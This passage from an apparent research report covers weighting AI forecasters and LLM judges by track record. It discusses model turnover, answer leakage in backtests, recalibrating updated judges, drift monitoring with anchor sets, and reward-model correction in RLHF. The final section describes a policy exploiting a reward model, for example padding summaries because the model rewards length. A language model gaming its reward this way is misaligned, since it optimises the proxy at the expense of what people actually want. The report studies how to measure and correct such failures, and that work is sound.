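| National, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| National, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| National, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| States, 2 weeks | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| States, 4 weeks | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| States, 6 weeks | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

At the national level, a six-week window worked best in 2023–24 but worst in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit such seasons because they adapt faster. A short window can help if a new leader stays ahead for longer than the results take to arrive, so this need not contradict the lesson of the Delta wave.

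For the states, weights based on a two-week window beat equal weights in all three seasons, though by only 3% to 4% in the last two. State forecasts provide many more scores per week than the single national series, so short records are less noisy. But the two-week window was one of several options tested after the fact, and the CDC researchers still consider the plain median the safer choice.

Records also couldn't be carried from one season to the next because the teams' models differed from year to year, so the weights started afresh each autumn and the test began only after six weeks of forecasts. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) gives influenza forecasters equal weights in the first week of a season and lets the weights separate as results come in. It reports good results, but only for forecasts one week ahead, where feedback is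 quickest, and only with teams that never missed a week.

Ray and colleagues suggest making weights depend on the state of the epidemic, so that a model good at spotting the start of a wave gets more influence when cases begin to rise and less near a peak. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes a similar approach, a panel of 14 models whose weights depend on the current reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Real epidemics offer few turning points, so the weights for each reproduction number are learned from simulated outbreaks and stay fixed when the panel forecasts real ones. Such weights can reflect earlier peaks however long ago they happened, whereas a 12-week window may contain no peak.

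## AI forecasters that are replaced before their questions resolve

The COVID-19 hub waited at most four weeks for results. AI forecasters often answer questions that take months to resolve, and a newer model may replace them before then, when they have hardly any track record that could go stale.

Suppose a panel uses a model for four months and asks it 100 questions a month at an even rate, each resolving after three months. When the panel retires the model, only the forecasts from its first month have resolved, a quarter of the total. With six-month questions, none have. In general, if a model is in use for T months and its questions take D months to resolve, the share of its forecasts with a score at retirement is

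(T − D) / T

or zero if D is larger than T.

The record also arrives too late to be of much use. In the three-month example, the model makes its first 300 forecasts with no record and its last 100 with an average of 50 results. By the earlier estimate, fitted weights for two forecasters with squared errors of 0.10 and 0.12 need about 120 results to beat equal weights. This model has 100 results when it is replaced, and time decay would reduce their effective number.

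### How quickly developers replace models

Four months is a generous assumption. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* appears to set each model's earliest retirement date one year after its release. If so, the company released five versions of Claude Opus between February 5 and September 22, 2026, about one every two months. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates GPT-5.4 to March 5, GPT-5.5 to April 24 and GPT-5.6 to July 9. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. A panel that always switched to the newest model from either company would usually retire each model before its three-month questions resolved.

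Old models often stay available for a while after newer ones replace them. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, as 9to5Mac reports, and left ChatGPT about four months later, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use it. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 available for a year, long enough to score three quarters of its three-month forecasts. By then there were five newer versions of Opus. A panel therefore has to choose between an older model with a record of scored forecasts and a newer one that is probably better but has no record. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) advises bot builders to pick a current frontier reasoning model, which favors the newer one.

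Developers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new version on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. If a panel had asked "chat-latest" a three-month question on May 10, the result would have counted towards the track record of a model three updates newer than the one that made the forecast.

### Questions that have already resolved

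A panel can give a new model a long record on its first day by backtesting it, which means asking it questions that have already resolved while trying to keep the answers from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak.

The first is training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but the date isn't guaranteed. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in mid-November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed in October a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions from after the model's release.

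Either precaution leaves a new model with very few questions. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives the model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, about four months before its launch. Of the three-month questions that opened after the cutoff, only those from the first five weeks had resolved by launch day. A two-month gap after the cutoff would have excluded all of them.

Search tools leak answers too, even with a date filter, because websites update pages without changing the date shown. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to January through September 2024. They got a page dated January 14 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology,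 which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to "no", and a model that knows the date of the test can infer this. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

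Models can also find and copy human forecasts on old questions. A panel that already includes a human crowd would then give the crowd's skill extra weight by crediting it to the models.

Leaked answers distort a panel's weights most when they help some members more than others. Newer models usually have later training cutoffs, so their training data can include more of the answers. Suppose two equally skilled models would each have a Brier score of 0.20 on unseen questions, but the newer one was trained on the answers to 10% of the test questions and scores 0 on those. Its overall score falls to 0.18. Inverse-error weighting would give it 53% of the weight instead of 50%, but exponential weighting over a long record would give it far more weight than the other model.

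AI forecasters came close to the best humans later in live tests than in backtests. In May 2026, Metaculus noted that every outside claim of bots matching the best humans relied on questions that had already resolved. Professional forecasters had led in all four live comparisons that Metaculus ran up to mid-2025, according to its *AI forecasting in 2026*. The near-tie described earlier came only in the summer of 2026.

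### Quick questions and early results

Live questions that resolve quickly avoid most leaks. Metaculus runs a small tournament called MiniBench every two weeks. A model that forecasts two-week questions for four months would have almost 90% of its forecasts scored by the time it is retired. But a good record on quick questions may not carry over to slow ones. A forecaster can do well over two weeks by finding the latest news and assuming that little will change, but over six months it needs a better idea of how often things change. Paleka and colleagues warn that limiting a test to questions that resolve in time can skew its topics, and they see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks generalizes.

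Waiting for slow questions creates a different bias, because the first results are unrepresentative. A question such as "Will this happen within six months?" can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the end. Suppose a panel asks 100 such questions and the event happens in 30 of them, at evenly spaced times. One forecaster gives every event a 30% chance, and another gives every event a 60% chance.

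| Time since the forecasts | Questions resolved | Brier score at 30% | Brier score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15, all yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 6 months | 100, of which 30 yes | 0.21 | 0.30 |

After three months, inverse-error weights would give the worse forecaster 75% of the influence. The panel can avoid this by adding each question to the record only at its deadline, even if the question resolves early, but then it loses the benefit of early results.

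Short records also tend to depend on a few big events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that treats an evenly balanced election as certain and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess. If each of those questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes under one winner and 10% under the other, an honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler gets about 0.09 if it guessed the winner and 0.73 if it didn't. Its expected score is much worse, but half the time it will have a much better record. Because the questions all depend on the same election, a hundred of them are hardly more informative than one.

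### Records from related models

A panel could instead give a new model its predecessor's record. This assumes the two are similar, but models from the same family can differ a lot. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The researchers registered all the predictions while fundraising was still open, so no answers could leak. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by number of wins.

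Most versions of GPT-5 produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. But GPT-5 Nano, the smallest, had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.65 with the others and was much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in the tournament, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse. These results show that a shared name is weak evidence of similar skill, but they compare models of the same generation, so they don't show how similar a successor would be.

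General test scores are another possible basis for a new member's starting weight, since developers often publish them at launch. Across 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, explained 32% of the variation in forecasting accuracy, compared with 9% for a programming test and 4% for a test of broad knowledge. That could justify a small adjustment, though the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the tournament despite doing well on most common benchmarks.

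### Learned weights on ForecastBench

The best results for fitted weights on AI forecasters come from Peng and colleagues, who tested pairs drawn from 16 overlapping groups. The members of each group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. With fitted weights, at least one pair matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 8 under equal weights. Teams of three to five did so in 11 or 12 groups, so extra members added little.

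These counts somewhat overstate the pairs' success, because Peng and colleagues picked the best pair by its score on the test questions, while a panel would have to pick it beforehand. Rescaling also accounts for some of the success. When Peng and colleagues rescaled the weaker forecasters without combining them, one of them matched or beat the strongest in 7 groups. Combining still helped, since the best rescaled forecaster equalled the best pair in only 2 groups.

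Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so their design doesn't test whether weights stay useful over time. In the main experiment, the training and test halves could even contain parts of the same question. For example, "Will it rain in both cities?" could be in the training half and "Will it rain in City A but not in City B?" in the test half.

The fitted weights differ between older and newer groups of models, which suggests that they would have gone out of date. In the nine groups without Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.80, so the forecasts were scaled down by a fifth to a third. In the seven groups that include it, which consist mostly of newer models, the weights add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, so the forecasts were barely scaled. Better models, a different mix of questions or both could explain the change.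 A panel that kept a total weight of 0.66 from the older groups would have turned two 90% forecasts from newer models into a combined forecast of about 60%.

A proper test would fit the weights on results available by a certain date and apply them to later forecasts by the same models. This is difficult because models are replaced so quickly. One group includes GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had released three successors to it by September 11, 2026, when the last questions in the dataset resolved. Bastani and colleagues had the same problem with their ForecastBench update in October 2025, when a reader remarked that the results covered the leading models of six months earlier and asked about GPT-5.

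### Combining forecasters or picking the best

The Kickstarter tournament gave less encouraging results for panels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the projects had a correlation of 0.74 with the money they raised. Csaszar and colleagues combined the models' rankings in several unweighted ways, and almost every combination did worse than Gemini alone, including the top three models and all the models. The one exception they highlight, Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

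This is consistent with the ForecastBench result, because the tournament didn't test fitted weights and compared each combination with a winner that nobody could have identified in advance. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, and the models' accuracy rankings in the two tests correlated at about 0.54. If accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution, the top model of 19 in one sample would on average come about fifth in the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed among the strongest, but a panel that chose a single forecaster based on 30 results would often choose the wrong one.

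Averaging also helps less when models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. For two equally good forecasters, averaging would then reduce the mean squared error by about 12%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Wrong weights therefore cost little when the members are about equally good. When they aren't, an old member can quickly become useless. With a correlation of r, the weaker of two forecasters deserves a positive weight only if its mean squared error is less than

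1 / r²

times the other's, which is about 1.7 times here. Beyond that point, the panel should drop the older model however long its record is.

### How current systems weight their members

Many AI forecasting systems don't use track records. One earlier study that Peng and colleagues review takes the median of twelve models' forecasts. ForecastBench's own combined forecasts use the median or an average of nine forecasts, from three models with three prompts each. The AIA Forecaster uses another language model as a supervisor to reconcile conflicting forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of its best-bot team without the recency weights it uses for its human community.

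Other methods do learn from past results. Igor Douven trained logistic regression and neural networks on forecasts from 15 models, and these outperformed the individual models and the classical averages. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, attributes such gains to the information in the models' disagreements. Such a rule depends on how particular models tend to disagree, so it may need retraining whenever one changes.

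Aitchison and colleagues tested all 101 ways they allowed of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best allocation used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But they chose and scored the allocations on the same 113 questions, so the result shows which allocation would have been best in hindsight. The test was also a backtest, since the questions resolved between May and July 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August.

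None of these methods makes older results count for less. In practice, replacing a model takes the place of time decay, because if the new model starts without a record, the switch discards all earlier results at once. Public leaderboards can help rebuild the record faster. Metaculus runs all major models on most of its questions with the same simple prompt, which produces more results than most panels could collect themselves. However, slow questions still take as long to resolve, and a model's accuracy with a simple prompt may differ from its accuracy inside a panel's own system.

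## Who keeps the record when a judge model is updated

A panel stores a judge's track record under a model's name, on the assumption that the name still refers to the same judge. When the developer updates the model, the panel has to decide how much of the old record to apply to the new version.

Time decay by the calendar handles this badly. Suppose that a panel discounts results with a 30-day half-life, and that an update lowers the strongest of the three judges from 90% to 60% overnight. Its discounted accuracy t days later is

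0.6 + 0.3 × 2^(−t/30).

The judge's recorded accuracy takes almost nine days to fall below the 84.5% it needs for its veto, even if the panel scores every case immediately. At 1,000 verdicts a day, the stale veto causes about 1,240 extra mistakes in that time. If the model stays the same for a year, the panel still loses most of its valid evidence.

### What a model name fixes

Developers make different promises about their model names. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID always refers to the same trained parameters, and an updated version gets a new ID. But the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks the words can change, which sometimes alters behavior slightly. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

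OpenAI has labelled responses with a code for the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. Four of the six names carried a date and supposedly referred to a fixed version. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't prove that the model's verdicts changed. A panel that started a new record for each new code would split a judge's results into dozens of records too small to be useful.

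Testing a judge's behavior is more informative. *KBF* (2026) describes a check that uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls. False alarms are a danger because an honest host may run the right model with different settings, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. A panel could run such a check every day and re-test a judge only when the check fails. But Ristea and Mavroudis warn that methods for telling models apart often miss changes within a single model, so a pass doesn't prove that the judge is the same.

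### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang had the old and new versions of three open-weight models score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions with known human reviews. They kept the proposals and the models' parameters fixed, so any difference beyond random variation came from the change of version. The whole study, including later tests on commercial models, took 14,882 model calls.

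They describe a judge's score for a proposal as

score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is the judge's assessment of each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the importance it gives to each. The number b is its general leniency, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. An update can change any of these:

- If only b changes, the scale moves. Scores go up or down, but the order of the proposals stays the same.
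- If w changes, the order changes too.
- If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses discrimination and gives almost everything the same score.

Recalibration can repair only the first of these, because it applies an increasing function to convert one version's scores into the other's. Suppose the old version weights soundness and novelty equally. Proposal A has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B has 4 and 8, so both score 6. If the new version gives soundness three quarters of the weight, A scores 7 and B scores 5, and no function can convert the same old score into two different new ones. If a judge has lost discrimination and gives every proposal the same score, no function can recover the differences between them.

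The table gives the results for the three updates. Shifts and separations are in standard deviations. Separation is how far apart the judge puts sound and flawed proposals.

| Update | Shift in average score | Rank correlation between versions | Share of the top 30% replaced | Separation, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 1.88, 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 1.00, 3.92 |
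| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 0.73, 0.24 |

The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It replaced 59% of the old selection, not far from the 70% that a random choice of 30% of the proposals would have replaced. Yet the model wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the scoring instructions restored part of the spread in scores. The same version's scores did not collapse on a set of 48 programs, some with deliberate bugs. A track record therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and its task, and a change to any of them can make it stale.

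Some of the turnover in the table is noise, because even the same version picks a somewhat different top 30% when it scores the proposals twice. In a separate comparison that measured this noise, the updates added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Qwen's update mainly shifted its scoring scale, and a recalibration fitted on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But the versions still differed on individual proposals. For both Qwen and Gemma, even a linear recalibration fitted on the full set of proposals reduced the spread of those differences by less than 8%.

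Gemma's ranking of the proposals improved with the update. The new version was stricter on proposals that the human reviewers had rated low and more lenient on those they had rated high. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A change in ranking is therefore a reason to re-test a judge, but not to reject it.

### Scores can move while accuracy stays put

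If a judge only picks the better of two answers, a change in its general severity does not affect its choice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested mostly this kind of judgment. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets.

Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a statistically robust gain, both from the smallest Qwen to the next size up. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was significantly better or worse than the one before, and on the pairwise datasets the differences were at most 2.2 points. LLMBar has only 419 examples, so the comparisons could easily miss a real change of a few points. Still, these results make the old version's accuracy a sensible first guess for the new one's,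 at least for pairwise verdicts. Upgrades also didn't remove known biases, since MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

Numerical scores are less stable. *LLM Judges as Raters* compares five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Portuguese exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points more harshly than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points more leniently than Nova Lite. If a school had switched to the newer Sonnet, its students' scores would have dropped even though their writing was no worse.

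A change in severity between versions can also mislead a panel about a judge's skill. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, agreement with human marks, measured by weighted kappa, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. But the correlation with human marks, which ignores overall severity, rose slightly from 0.51 to 0.53. A panel that weighted its members by kappa would demote the new version for a fault that recalibration could largely correct. The panel should therefore recalibrate the new version's scores before setting its weight.

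A few essays with human marks are enough for a rough correction. The typical error, averaged over the judges in the study, was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average deviation, measured on 10 essays, lowered it to 167, and measuring the deviation on 100 essays lowered it only to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays.

### An audit before the switch

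Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version on an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with known answers, before it scores anything that matters. Theirs has 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary. About 200 calls answer three questions in turn:

1. Can the new version still discriminate? If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if its separation is below 0.30, the panel shouldn't use it.
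2. Has the order changed? If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's agree when it repeats the task, the panel should rescore the old cases or keep the old version.
3. Has only the scale moved? If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ, the panel should recalibrate.

The size of the anchor set matters less than its composition. For Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. With eight anchors picked at random, 62% of the draws couldn't measure separation at all. Mistral's collapse was easy to detect from the repeated scores, but detecting it from separation took at least 40 anchors.

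The evidence for the thresholds is thin, because Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing most of the data and then tested them on only two more pairs of models. In one of these tests, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the decisions differed, so under the rule, recalibration was needed. Recalibration did help, lowering the share of decisions that differed on 220 other proposals from 33% to 19%.

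But the rule in that test used only the first and third questions. On the anchors, the rank correlation between the two GPT versions was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version, so the second question would have flagged a change in order and required rescoring. Qwen's update fails that question too. The second question may flag nearly every update, which makes it a poor guide unless the panel also sets a minimum size for the change.

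Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals, while GPT's was 0.45 and 0.73. A panel can rely on an anchor set to detect a broken judge, but it needs typical cases to estimate how much the panel's decisions will change.

### Did the judge change, or the system it judges?

An audit before the switch helps only if the panel knows a switch is coming. Otherwise, the first sign may be a drop in the scores a judge gives a product such as a chatbot, which could mean that the product got worse or that the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set that humans have scored in advance. The anchors and their human scores stay fixed while the product's outputs change, so only a change in the judge can systematically move its scores on the anchors.

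After every few product outputs, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the judge's score y and the human score h is

gap = (y − h + 1) / 2.

The method then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies that wealth by

1 + λ × (usual gap − gap)

where λ is the stake, chosen from earlier results only. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient.

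Suppose the usual gap is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the judge scores an anchor 0.2 lower than the humans did, the gap is 0.4 and the wealth grows by 10%. If that happened every time, the wealth would pass 100 after 49 anchors. As long as the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth stays the same on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

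Ordinary significance tests lose this protection when someone repeats them after every result. On the same data, a standard test repeated this way raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A second set of bets tracks the product's own scores. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within a set number of outputs, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. If both the judge and the product have changed, the method still points to the judge, because the product's scores can't be trusted until someone has checked the judge.

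Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and raised the scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors, one of them rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors, one of them rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

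The harder test used stricter scoring instructions, which made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the stricter instructions moved the scores further and the method was right in all 120 runs. Too few anchors can be worse than none, because they create false confidence in the wrong answer. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, the small anchor set led the method to wrongly attribute the drop to the product in 98 of 120 runs.

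The full method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. A cheap judge scores everything for 12.5% of that baseline, the strong judge scores a 30% sample, and the anchors add 20%. These figures exclude the cost of human labels. A cheaper set-up costs 21% of the baseline but misses most real declines in the product.

The bets track the judge's average gap, so they are best at detecting an overall shift in its scale. A version that became stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma 4 did with the proposals, could change the ranking a great deal but barely change the average. A panel that relies on this alarm should also check regularly whether the judge still ranks the anchors correctly.

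### Four rules for the successor

Once a panel's operators know that a judge has changed, they can let the new version inherit the old weight, start it at the same weight as every other member, let it inherit a discounted record, or set a new weight from its performance on an anchor set.

This example uses the three-judge panel again, with log-odds weights. One judge is updated while the other two stay at 70%. The old version has 200 cases on record, the discounted record keeps a tenth of them, and the anchor set has 50 cases. The table gives the expected number of mistakes in the panel's first 100 verdicts after the update, before it has scored any of them.

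| Rule | Judge improves from 70% to 90% | Judge falls from 90% to 60% | Judge stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the weight | 13 | 40 | 10 |
| Start from equal weight | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Inherit a discounted record | 13 | 40 | 10 |
| Re-test on anchors | 10 | 26 | 10 |

Discounting the record to a tenth changes nothing at first, because a judge with 18 right and 2 wrong still earns the veto. Once new results arrive, a judge ruined by the update keeps its veto for only about five more cases instead of 45. An improved judge needs about 530 cases to earn the veto if it inherits its weaker predecessor's full record, but only about 53 if it inherits a tenth. However, the short record makes the weight unstable. A judge that is still 90% accurate would lose its veto if it made two mistakes in the first five cases.

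If one update in ten ruins the judge and the others change nothing, equal weight causes about 2.9 avoidable mistakes per 100 verdicts, inheriting the old weight causes 1.4, and re-testing causes 0.4. Equal weight beats inheritance only if more than 18% of updates are ruinous, the same break-even point as before. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that ruinous updates are less common than that for pairwise verdicts, though two model families are a small sample.

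Re-testing does best because it is the only rule that uses evidence about the new version before that version votes. But 50 anchors are as noisy as a 50-case window, so a judge with 90% accuracy would still miss the veto about 12% of the time. Adding the discounted record to the anchor results doesn't reliably help. If the improved judge gets 45 of 50 anchors right, adding its predecessor's 14 out of 20 lowers its apparent accuracy from 90% to 84.3%, just below what the veto requires.

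If Gemma 4 had inherited Gemma 3's weight, a panel would have undervalued the best judge in the study. If the new Mistral had inherited its predecessor's weight, it would have kept influence while giving nearly every proposal the same score. In a panel that averages scores, a judge that always gives the same score doesn't change the ranking, but it can distort decisions at a fixed pass mark. If two judges give a proposal 5.5 each and the third always gives 7, the average is 6, so the proposal meets a pass mark of 6 when it should have failed. The anchor audit would have revealed both problems before the switch.

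Anchor sets need maintenance because their human scores can become outdated and newer models may have seen the cases in training. The newer Qwen recognized 29% of the proposals that Zhang and Yang used, compared with 12% for the older one. A panel can protect its anchors by keeping them private and replacing some from time to time. It should also store each judge's scores on the current anchors while that judge is still available. *LLM Judges as Raters* has no English scores for Claude Sonnet 4 because the hosting service cut off access to the model between the Portuguese and the English essays.

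## Judges and reward models facing outputs unlike those they were tested on

A judge can become less accurate even when its parameters stay the same, because the models it grades keep changing. Its track record is then based on the kinds of answers that current models no longer write. Time decay helps only if the panel keeps scoring the judge on new answers, which requires new labels. The main alternative is to weight past results by how similar they are to the current case, whatever their age.

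### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer ones, and vice versa. Their main test used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, solved 17% to 26% of these problems, and the newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, solved 42% to 50%. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model, so they couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. The test sets for older and newer models covered the same questions.

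The researchers started from three language models and trained each in three ways: by imitating good verdicts, by learning to prefer good verdicts to bad ones, and by both together. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. The table averages the judges' results on questions they had not seen in training.

| Judges | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
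|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer answers were harder to judge. Better evidence of staleness is that training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by 4.1 points on average and by up to 7.6. Judges trained on newer answers also did well on older ones, scoring from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above judges trained on older answers. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, where judges trained on older answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer ones and training on newer answers instead gained 1.3 to 4.4.

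A drop in performance that affects all of a panel's members equally does little harm to the panel's weights. Six of the judges trained on older answers were built on two Mistral models and used the same training data. Their ranking on newer answers was almost the same as on older ones, and only judges less than 3 points apart swapped places.

The weights become misleading when a panel mixes judges trained at different times. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of the largest Mistral judge with both methods combined. The version trained on older answers led 71.4% to 68.5% on older answers but trailed 65.2% to 71.1% on newer ones. A panel that set its weights from results on older answers would favor the wrong judge for current work, even though neither judge had changed since the test.

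New questions hurt the judges' performance more than new answers did. The judges scored about 5 points higher on average on new answers to their training questions than on unseen questions, and one scored 10 points higher. Untrained models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by less than 2 points, so most of the gap comes from the judges having trained on the questions. A track record earned on a judge's own training questions therefore overstates its accuracy on new questions, as a leak would.

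Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also gave three of the older judges a further, shorter round of training on newer answers, which they describe as a balanced way to adapt. On unseen questions, this raised accuracy on newer answers by only 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for judges trained on newer answers from the start.

### Why reward models lose accuracy during training

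The models that a judge grades may take months to change, but a reward model can face new kinds of output within hours, because its own scores cause the change. In RLHF, developers sample pairs of answers from a starting model, people choose the better answer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model R to those choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

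1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

Training then pushes the language model towards high-reward answers, which look less and less like the answers people compared.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more data from the starting model would not solve this. A reward model simplifies human preferences, and training finds the simplification that best fits the answers in the data. Suppose a starting model writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and people usually prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model could fit these choices well by rewarding length. Once the language model has learned to write 100-word summaries, the same rule rewards padding. More comparisons of the short summaries would not correct the rule, because it fits those summaries well.

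They illustrate the effect with an artificial task in which each "answer" is a point on a plane and the true reward is a wavy surface. They fitted a very small neural network to comparisons of points near the center. It ranked those points well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the training algorithm moved to other parts of the plane. The true reward rose at first, then declined.

Developers usually limit the damage by penalizing the model during training for moving away from its starting version. The penalty keeps the outputs in the region where the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

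### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current outputs. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs from the starting model.
2. Train the language model with it for a while, in most experiments for 100,000 sampled answers.
3. For each labelled pair, calculate how much more likely the current model is to write those two answers than the starting model was.
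4. Refit the reward model, weighting each pair by that ratio.
5. Resume training with the new reward model, and from now on penalize distance from the current model instead of the starting model.

They then repeat steps 2 to 5. For answers a and b, the weight in step 4 is

w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) × π_start(b)]

where π is the probability that a model writes the answer. The prompts and the human preferences are the same under both models, so they cancel out of the ratio. With enough data, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the current outputs.

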